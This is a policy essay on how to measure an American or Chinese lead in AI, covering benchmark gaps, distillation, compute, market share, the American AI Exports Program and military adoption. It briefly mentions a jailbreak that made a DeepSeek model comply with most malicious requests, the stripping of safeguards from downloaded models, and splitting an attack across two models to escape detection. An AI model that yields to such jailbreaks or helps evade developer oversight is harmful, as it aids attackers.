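The Stanford figure looks different from the others mostly because of its unit. A percentage of an Arena score has no fixed meaning, since the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, users would vote as before, but the American lead would shrink from 2.7 percent to less than 2 percent. With leading models at roughly 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The gap really had almost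 closed for everyday requests, though harder tests still separated the models.

Other percentage gaps likewise can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the underlying scores rise. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent.

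CAISI's estimates are larger partly because of the models it tested and its use of private tests. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored below two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on Epoch's index when it came out. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noted that two of DeepSeek's widest gaps were on benchmarks that only CAISI can run. The commenter thought DeepSeek had probably tuned its model for public tests, but also gave a less charitable reading, that a US agency had found American models to be best on tests nobody else could check. The middle of the range has some outside support from Britain's AI Security Institute, which put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

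A reasonable estimate is that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones in the summer of 2026. That estimate predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled in September. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### Kimi K3 and the top of one ranking

Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end coding ranking. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost about 40 percent less. Its developer, Moonshot, also promised to release the weights within two weeks. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3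 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more cautious and thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

David Sacks responded the next day. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, blaming bans on building new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports. He called for "permissionless innovation" with targeted safeguards. Sacks usually measures success by market share, but here he treated a model ranking as the warning sign.

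The ranking doesn't support his explanation very well. Only five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block unsafe models, which was too late to have much effect on the American models that Kimi K3 beat. An American approval rule also wouldn't directly restrict a Chinese company's release.

Other tests put Kimi K3 well behind. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. So in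 the same month China led in one kind of coding and trailed badly in hard mathematics and hacking.

### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released publicly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. TheWhiteBox reports that Epoch's cyber index put it about seven months ahead of the trend, with clearer evidence that it was better at exploiting software flaws than at finding them.

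Public scores probably understate the American lead, because Chinese companies have tended to publish their best models quickly. This may be changing, as Anthropic thinks some of them now keep their best models proprietary. Nobody outside the companies knows how the secret models compare.

### Distillation

The answers developers collect for distillation can include worked solutions, code and the steps the stronger model took when using software tools. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

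Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to SCSP. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Intermediaries known as transfer stations relay the requests and hide their origin. The counts are Anthropic's own, and the company wants Washington to act against the practice. But the practice is well documented. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models.

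The share of China's progress that comes from distillation is much less certain. The number of exchanges is a poor guide. MiniMax's June model scored 147.8 on Epoch's index, almost 10 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3, though Anthropic accuses MiniMax of nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing gap cannot show how much of the progress is due to copying and how much to good Chinese engineering.

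American companies got better at blocking distillation in the autumn of 2026, which began a natural experiment in how much Chinese labs depend on it. According to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), this was part of the reason Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5. If the delays continue, they will be better evidence of that dependence than any count of the accounts used for distillation.

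A company that learns mainly by distilling a rival's model can get close to it but will find it harder to pass it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between capabilities that China derives from the United States and those it develops with its own chips, talent and data. Only the homegrown capabilities would keep improving as fast as before if American models stopped improving.

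### Compute as a measure of the lead

Compute is another way to measure the lead. It is harder to inflate than a test score, and it indicates which models a country will be able to train next year. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This compares two companies' annual production and does not account for other chipmakers on either side, or for American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

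Comparing whole countries, Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. Bauschard notes in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers, though sources count them differently and the number of buildings is a poor guide to the chips inside.

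If leading developers' compute grows fourfold each year, a country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would be about 21 months behind. The measured gap in capability is much smaller, so Chinese developers are making up for many of their missing chips through distillation, rented computers and efficient engineering. Anthropic expects the chip gap to matter more once those routes close, because experiments that improve algorithms also need chips. The Commerce Department started to close the rental route on November 19, 2026, with a licensing rule for Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses that access completely.

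### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, Anthropic set a target for American models to lead China's by 12 to 24 months in 2028, when it expects AI to transform the economy and the balance of power. With that lead, China would not match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If models improve by 14 points a year, the lead would be 14 to 28 points, several times the 5-point gap of July 2026. Twenty-eight points is roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026).

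Anthropic's argument starts with dangerous capabilities such as those of Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic reasons, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Armed forces could deploy a new capability within weeks. A better model would also speed up research in chips and biotechnology and attract more customers, which is why Anthropic considers capability the main driver of the other fronts.

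Anthropic also expects a large lead to make AI safer. When the two sides are close, companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. A lead would give American companies time to be careful, but they might not use it that way.

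The target is achievable if the recent restrictions work. Forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. An American model passed that score in April 2026, so the forecast implies a 27 percent chance that Chinese models would take more than ten months to match it. Anthropic gives good reasons to prefer a longer lead, but it doesn't explain why 12 months would be enough or why 6 would not.

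### Does a lead of a few months matter?

In July 2025, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* called the American edge "largely meaningless", because innovations spread broadly and quickly through the industry. Epoch's record supports the point about speed, as Chinese developers have matched each American advance in about seven months on average. But every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. Fast imitation limits how long each advantage lasts but doesn't stop the leader from gaining another.

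The benefit of a seven-month lead depends on the capability. In cybersecurity, the leader can fix many flaws before attackers have a similar model, and those flaws stay fixed after the lead ends. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A seven-month lead in writing marketing copy probably has little lasting benefit.

The claim that capability drives the other fronts is weaker. American models led throughout the years when Chinese factories installed far more robots than American factories did. Axios also doubted that the United States and its allies would switch to Chinese suppliers even if their AI were better, because language and culture tie customers to a product. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting near-frontier AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. Capability helps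 with adoption and sales, but it could easily fail to secure them on its own.

Stefan Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI and education, asks which capabilities a country should lead on, by how much and for how long. He adds that an advantage has to work outside the test, at scale and against the other side's countermeasures. A general leaderboard ranking meets none of these conditions. A better criterion would be that, through 2028, American defenders have a model at least as good at finding software flaws as any Chinese model 12 months before China has that model. Officials could check whether this was happening and would know why it mattered. They would need separate criteria for biology and for AI research.

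### The strategy that follows

A government that wants the largest gap can speed up its own developers or slow its rival's. Sacks emphasizes speeding up American developers through fewer rules and more data centers and energy. Anthropic puts more emphasis on slowing Chinese developers, and recommends stopping chip smuggling, closing their access to American chips in foreign data centers, restricting chipmaking equipment and punishing distillation. Both would keep adding compute at home.

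Protecting the lead has a commercial cost. Any customer who can query a model can collect its answers, so the safest policy is to withhold the best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and give up those sales. A larger lead may also provoke sabotage, as a race to AGI could, and Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan before the American advantage became durable.

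Leading on model capability justifies less risk than reaching AGI first, because a country that loses the lead can win it back. Falling from four months ahead to two months behind would hardly justify releasing a model without testing it. A lead could justify more risk if it grew into a decisive strategic advantage because AI was doing the research, but that possibility depends on the same doubtful premises as the case for reaching AGI first.

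## Supplying most of the world's AI

Under this definition, a country wins if most of the world uses its AI technology, even if its models are not the best. The Trump White House has favored this definition, and two of its advisers have tried to explain how to measure it.

### The 80 percent test

In June 2025, David Sacks said that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Five weeks later in Pittsburgh, he repeated the percentage and the five-year period but applied them to market share instead of compute, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). Both times, he described losing as Huawei having 80 percent.

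This is close to a complete victory criterion. It has a threshold, a date (the middle of 2030) and a reason, since Sacks said that losing would harm the economy, affect the military and shift the balance of power. But under many outcomes, neither country would win. If American companies had 60 percent of the market in 2030 and Chinese companies had 30 percent, neither country would have reached the 80 percent threshold.

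The quantity is the least settled part, because "global compute" could mean the chips that American companies design or the data centers that they run. The United States has probably already passed 80 percent by chip design, since the forecast that Anthropic cites is for Huawei to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The United States is less dominant in data centers abroad. American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States in 2025 and directly operated more than a quarter of the facilities, according to *America's AI Exports Program*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank IFP.

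Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". He wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and suggested counting tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* called this aspirational, because it is hard to know how many tokens Chinese systems process. Krishnan gave no threshold or date. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), he told another audience that month that the United States could build "an insurmountable lead".

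### Different winners in one country

Different countries can lead in compute, tokens and revenue, even within a single market. A hypothetical country could buy 90 percent of its AI chips and 60 percent of its cloud services from American companies, while Chinese open-weight models process 70 percent of its tokens and local companies supply 80 percent of its applications.

Suppose the country spends $10 billion a year on AI, divided among the layers as in the table. Each layer's figure is what its suppliers keep after paying the layer below, so no dollar counts twice. Users download the Chinese models for free, so all the spending on models goes to American companies.

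| Layer | Who supplies it | Spending | American revenue | Chinese revenue | Local revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90% American, 10% Chinese | $4.0bn | $3.6bn | $0.4bn | – |
| Cloud | 60% American, 40% local | $3.0bn | $1.8bn | – | $1.2bn |
| Models | 30% of tokens American, 70% Chinese | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | – | – |
| Applications | 20% American, 80% local | $2.0bn | $0.4bn | – | $1.6bn |
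| Total | | $10.0bn | $6.8bn | $0.4bn | $2.8bn |

The United States wins when measured by chips, with a 90 percent share that passes the 80 percent test Sacks set in June 2025. China wins when measured by tokens, with 70 percent, but its companies collect only 4 percent of the revenue. American companies collect 68 percent, which falls short of Sacks's threshold. People there mostly see local brands.

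The revenue share can also change even if no customer switches supplier. If chips become cheaper and applications sell better, spending might shift to $2 billion for chips, $2 billion for cloud, $1 billion for models and $5 billion for applications. The American share would then fall from 68 percent to 50 percent.

The right measure depends on why market share matters. Revenue fits if the goal is for foreign customers to pay for American research, and what an American supplier could refuse to deliver fits if the goal is leverage over other governments. Token counts are the better guide to whose models answer people's questions.

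### Who uses whose AI in 2026

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI, up from 17.8 percent in the first, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). These figures measure the size of the market but not whose AI people use. Microsoft adjusts usage data from its own products for differences in devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI adoption 2025*. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone and few own a Windows computer.

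Microsoft also estimated that, at the end of 2025, DeepSeek's share of use was 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* puts the figure for Russia at about 43 percent. Of these countries, DeepSeek passed the 80 percent mark only in China. In the others, American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. Some users did not actively choose DeepSeek, because it was often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

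Developers who build their own products often get models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones there in total downloads, and developers now make more modified versions of Chinese models than of American ones, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve millions of customers while another never runs. The count also leaves out most of the best American models, because their developers do not release the weights.

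OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single connection, publishes the token counts that Krishnan was looking for. In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row.

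These totals leave out the models below ninth place, which together handled about 80 trillion tokens. Even if all of those tokens had gone to American models, the American total would have been 99 trillion, so China would still have led on OpenRouter. Its lead grew the following week, when the Chinese models on the list processed 166 trillion tokens, according to 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026), an AI-generated article based on the platform's data.

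The harder problem is that OpenRouter's figures don't cover usage elsewhere. 刘 (2026) points out in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that they exclude developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps such as chatbots. Most ChatGPT conversations don't count. OpenRouter's customers may well also care more about price than most AI users, since they chose a service that makes prices easy to compare.

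American companies do better when OpenRouter ranks models by spending. In the largest subcategory, implementation (writing working software), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22 percent of spending, more than twice the share of the runner-up, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's most popular model processed 31 percent of all tokens on the platform but accounted for only 5 percent of spending on implementation.

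OpenRouter also illustrates the difference between relative and absolute gains, because American developers lost market share there while gaining a great deal of business. The whole platform handled about 7 trillion tokens in a week in November 2025, when eight of the top nine models came from outside China. A year later, three American models alone handled more than twice that.

China exports very few AI chips. Huawei and the software company iFlytek advertise complete AI systems to foreign buyers, but IFP could not establish that they had sold any outside China. Selling one 16-chip machine to each of iFlytek's 70 listed destinations would total 1,120 chips. Some systems on Huawei's online marketplace advertise Nvidia chips and can run American models, so their sale would be hard to credit to either country.

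### Low prices and open weights

Chinese developers have had to make their models cheap to run because they have fewer chips and less money than their American rivals. Many use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. They also store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computing power but somewhat reduces quality. Open weights let customers run the models on computers they already have.

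Some American companies use Chinese AI models or have considered them. According to Chan, Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast, capable and inexpensive. Liang (2026) reports in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* that in June 2026 Microsoft was considering a modified DeepSeek model for Copilot Cowork, one of its office products, as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek the year before.

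The price advantage may not last. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, attributes the Chinese lead on OpenRouter to cost efficiency but notes that American developers are cutting their costs too (陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

### How hard it is to switch

Supporters of the market-share criterion argue that customers who adopt a country's AI will find it hard to switch. They expect these customers' payments to fund research in the supplying country, and their dependence to give that country political leverage and security.

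Countries that adopt one supplier's AI are expected to find it hard to switch to another's, a problem called lock-in. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* claims that once a country has built its hospitals, power grid or financial system on American AI, the choice becomes "nearly impossible to reverse". The precedent usually cited is 5G mobile networks. Huawei sold network equipment around the world, and Washington's later campaign to get other countries to avoid Chinese technology had mixed results.

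Models are much easier to replace than phone networks. A developer on OpenRouter can often switch by changing the model name in a line of code and checking that the product still works. That is probably why the rankings could turn over so completely in a year. Microsoft's interest in DeepSeek suggests that even a company with a large stake in OpenAI doesn't consider itself tied to OpenAI's models.

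Cloud services are harder for customers to leave. A hospital that keeps its records, software and AI tools with one provider has to move all of them, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator if it wants to switch. IFP therefore wants the US government to favor American-run cloud services over sales of chips alone, since a buyer of American chips can still run Chinese software on them. Some customers do leave cloud providers, however. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) recounts how France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, argued for years about whether the US government could access it, and eventually moved to a French provider.

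Chips are the hardest layer to judge. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to adapt it for others, which discourages switching. But Chan testified that Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent by 2025. American export controls forced part of that change, so the case is unusual, but it shows that a large country can reduce its dependence on foreign chips within a few years if it has to, at considerable expense.

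Lock-in is weakest for models, where China's share is growing fastest, and stronger for cloud services and chips, where the United States leads. A Chinese lead in model downloads should therefore worry Washington less than an equal lead in cloud contracts would.

### Whether market share pays for research

The United States has benefited before from its technology companies' sales abroad. The companies reinvested the earnings at home and set technical defaults that others had to accept, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*. Foreign sales could matter even more now because research and data centers cost so much.

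However, the mechanism depends on revenue, and free downloads produce none. Chan notes that American companies have been far more successful at earning money directly because they keep their models closed. In the example above, Chinese models process 70 percent of the tokens, but their developers earn nothing from this use that could pay for researchers.

Free models can still bring in revenue indirectly. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are expanding their cloud services abroad, and a developer who already uses Qwen may be more willing to rent computers from Alibaba. Free models also push down the prices American companies can charge. If an American company has to halve its price to keep a customer, it keeps its market share but loses half the revenue from that customer. That can reduce its research budget even if the Chinese model earns nothing.

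So revenue, or better still profit, fits this part of the argument much better than tokens do. By that measure American companies were clearly ahead in 2026.

### Leverage and the fear of it

A supplier's government has leverage if it can credibly threaten to cut the customer off. Washington can block new chip shipments, and American companies can end access to their cloud services and closed models. Beijing cannot recall open-weight models that users have already downloaded, though Chinese developers could withhold the next version. The free models that give China its lead in tokens are therefore a weak source of leverage.

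The security argument is stronger for hardware and hosted services than for downloaded models. A company that uses DeepSeek's app sends its questions to DeepSeek. If it runs the downloaded model on its own servers instead, it can keep its data private, although the model may still have hidden flaws or political bias. American-run cloud services also give the US government some protection, because the operator can check who its customers are and stop serving them.

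Leverage also works against lock-in, because countries that expect a supplier to use its power have a reason to avoid depending on it. In 2026 Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. European governments were already looking for ways to reduce their dependence, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. Just Security's *Export controls* reports that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from predictable export rules.

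Many governments want what they call sovereign AI, which usually means control over the data centers, data or models that their country uses. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to deal with both Washington and Beijing, and an open-weight model on local computers is obviously attractive to them, whoever made it. The 80 percent test has no category for such countries, since a market in which local companies do most of the work is neither an American nor a Chinese victory.

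### The American AI Exports Program

The main American policy built on this criterion is an export program that Trump ordered in July 2025. The Commerce Department asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a package that covers the whole AI stack. American diplomats then present the packages to governments and customers, who can buy single layers instead of a whole package.

Under the rules, at least 51 percent of the value of the packages' hardware should be US-made, and the models should come from majority American-owned companies. Chinese companies cannot take part, and the consortia cannot use Chinese open-weight models. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the lead supplier in its own country, as the French developer Mistral might be in France.

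The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the US AI export program by the end of June 2026. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*), but former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected, according to GPPi. Either way, the number of applications is a poor measure of demand, because the applicants are sellers.

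On November 16, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The chosen groups get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). On November 30 the department opened a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

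The program's results so far are mostly announced plans. The first project officials promoted as part of it was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already do business. Just Security warns that Washington may take credit for sales that would have happened anyway. To guard against this, IFP proposes that the government count only the share of a project it financed, and track how much of each data center's capacity customers use and how many renew their contracts. Announcements are a poor measure of success because projects can stall, as a planned Microsoft data center in Kenya reportedly has.

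The program's money is also limited. Two federal lenders, the main likely sources of financing, have about $305 billion for the next six years, which must also cover mines, power plants and other projects. The largest American cloud companies plan to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Federal loans will probably matter most in poorer markets that those companies would otherwise neglect.

A separate deal with Qatar is larger than anything the program has announced. On November 23, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, including 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). All 300,000 would count toward Sacks's share of compute, but only the 200,000 in American-operated data centers would add to the American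 share of cloud services.

Washington is also making American chips harder to buy in some countries. Three days after it named the consortia, Commerce began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers would pass them on to China. IFP had suggested four of these five countries as early targets for the export program. American companies are exempt if they report their activities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule therefore favors American-run cloud services over chips that local companies own. That may produce stronger lock-in, but many governments are trying to avoid this kind of dependence.

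### Selling widely, and the risks of doing so

A government that wants the largest market share should help its companies sell as much as possible to as many countries as possible by lowering prices, financing buyers in contested markets and meeting their demands for local control. It also has a reason to support open-weight models. Chan suggests that Washington offer American developers incentives to release more of them, because Chinese models otherwise face little competition in that part of the market. Releasing models openly is nearly the opposite of the secrecy that a race to AGI would require.

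Wide access is the main risk of this strategy. Chips can end up with smugglers or with a government that uses them for surveillance. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot see what they do with it. Competition may also discourage companies from checking identities or refusing doubtful requests, since annoyed customers can go elsewhere. Chan warns that a skilled attacker could split a job between American and Chinese models so that neither developer sees enough to be suspicious.

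Governments can reduce some of these risks without losing many sales. The Qatar deal, for instance, includes rules on physical security, remote access and checks on customers. Such rules can work for a data center, but they are nearly useless once a model's weights are public.

This criterion gives much less reason to rush the development of more powerful AI. Chinese models led OpenRouter for 30 weeks while trailing the best American models in capability, so a delay of a few months at the frontier need not reduce market share much. A long delay would reduce it more, because the customers who spend the most still tend to choose the strongest models. But selling more cloud services does not require skipping safety tests or preparing to sabotage a rival's data centers, and a serious accident could drive customers away.

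How much risk is worth taking also depends on how strong lock-in turns out to be. If customers can switch within a year, a country that loses them can win them back with a better or cheaper product. If a power grid needs ten years to change its supplier, the first sale is worth much more, and a government could reasonably subsidize it and accept some risk of smuggling. Even then, a country that missed the sale would lose business and influence, a much smaller loss than the permanent defeat that proponents of a race to AGI fear.

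## Gaining a military advantage

A country that falls behind in military AI could lose a war, which would be much worse than losing sales. AI gives a country a military advantage if it makes that country's forces more likely to succeed in a particular mission against a particular opponent.

AI gives a military advantage only when armed forces are using it, and the advantage depends on the mission and the opponent. Software that plans supply routes well may be useless for tracking missiles, and a drone that works against a militia may fail against an army that can jam its signals. Each country could also be ahead in a different mission. For example, Chinese forces might be better at finding ships near their own coast, while American submarines might be better at avoiding detection.

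### From the best model to a better force

The country with the best model may not have the best-equipped forces, because armies take time to put new software into service. If each side uses its own country's models, a simple sum gives the lead in the field:

lead in the field = developers' lead + rival's delay − own delay

Suppose American developers are four months ahead of Chinese developers, the Pentagon takes nine months to field a new model, and the Chinese military takes three. Chinese forces would field an equivalent model seven months after the American one is developed (4 + 3), two months before American forces field theirs. If the Pentagon cut its delay to one month, American forces would lead by six months. These figures are invented, but they show how cutting delays can matter more than building a better model.

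In a strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out to cut its delays. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and told officials to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables".

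Hegseth also started seven projects with monthly progress reports. Three concern combat: one tests new ways to fight with and against AI, one develops AI agents that help run battles, and one builds simulations. Two concern intelligence and deterrence, and the last two concern everyday work. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which to remove "blockers".

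In the memorandum, Hegseth wrote that officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment or estimate either risk. His statement applies both to a chatbot that drafts letters and to an agent that helps choose targets.

The memorandum does not fully define what counts as winning. Its goal is "military AI dominance", but it sets no threshold for reaching it, and the public text never mentions China.

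In June 2026, Trump signed a broader memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in defense and intelligence. It also prioritizes fast adoption and drops several layers of review, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). But it requires AI to be reliable and controllable, orders common testing methods, and keeps commanders personally accountable. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

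### What the Pentagon can count

The number of users is the easiest result to count. When Trump returned to office, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). That same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher official figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A platform's users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used it, so either the officials counted differently or one figure was out of date.

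Much of this use is office work. Officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Faster reports save money and may free officers for more useful tasks, but they do not weaken an enemy.

The department has also struggled to achieve the speed it ordered. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), nearly eight months after Hegseth's memorandum. In September, officials were still planning to extend frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, also warned of a shortage of compute and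 wanted models of the right size for each task. That is hard to reconcile with giving everyone the latest model.

| Measure | How it can improve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People using GenAI.mil | More staff write documents with chatbots | Whether any unit fights better |
| Days from a model's release to its deployment | Officials approve and install models sooner | Whether troops know when to trust the model |
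| Time from finding a target to striking it | Software sorts intelligence faster | Whether it was the right target |
| Missions completed in exercises against a skilled opponent | Forces perform better | How a real enemy would adapt |

A department could improve on the first three measures without gaining any combat advantage. Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, similarly argue in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that Hegseth's strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact" and said they would help decide funding. But he left officials to work out what impact means. Counting users is much easier than measuring impact, so officials will probably rely on user counts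 unless somebody insists on realistic exercises.

### Adoption-capacity theory

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but gained less from it than its rivals did. Its admirals had built their careers on battleships, so they used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield whose planes could attack without them.

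In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such cases with his adoption-capacity theory. According to the theory, a military needs money, especially for hardware, and the ability to reorganize in order to adopt an innovation. How fast the innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on these two requirements. Reorganizing is harder if the innovation changes what the military sees as its main task or threatens the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

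To apply the theory, Horowitz asks how a technology might change how wars are fought, how well different militaries could use it, and how quickly it will spread. A country keeps its lead longer if the technology is expensive, has only military uses and requires difficult changes to how a military is organized. Stealth aircraft meet all these conditions, but railroads were not purely military, since companies everywhere built them to carry goods. In the mid-19th century, every European country had railroads, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same.

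Under this theory, GenAI.mil seems a poor source of lasting advantage. Chatbots are commercial products that fit easily into existing office routines, which explains why so many people adopted them within a year. The Chinese military could adopt its own chatbots just as easily for the same reasons. Swarms of cheap drones could bring a longer lead because they require new tactics, training and careers, but they are also the technology a proud air force is most likely to resist. Horowitz gives the example of the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The US military declined to fund it further.

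Horowitz developed the theory for mature innovations and warned that it needed adapting for AI. The theory is also prone to hindsight bias, because it is often unclear whether a military can adopt an innovation until it has tried. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI systems, each built for one task. A general-purpose agent that could redesign an army's procedures might lower the organizational barrier to adoption, though generals would still have to accept the new design.

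### China's "intelligentization"

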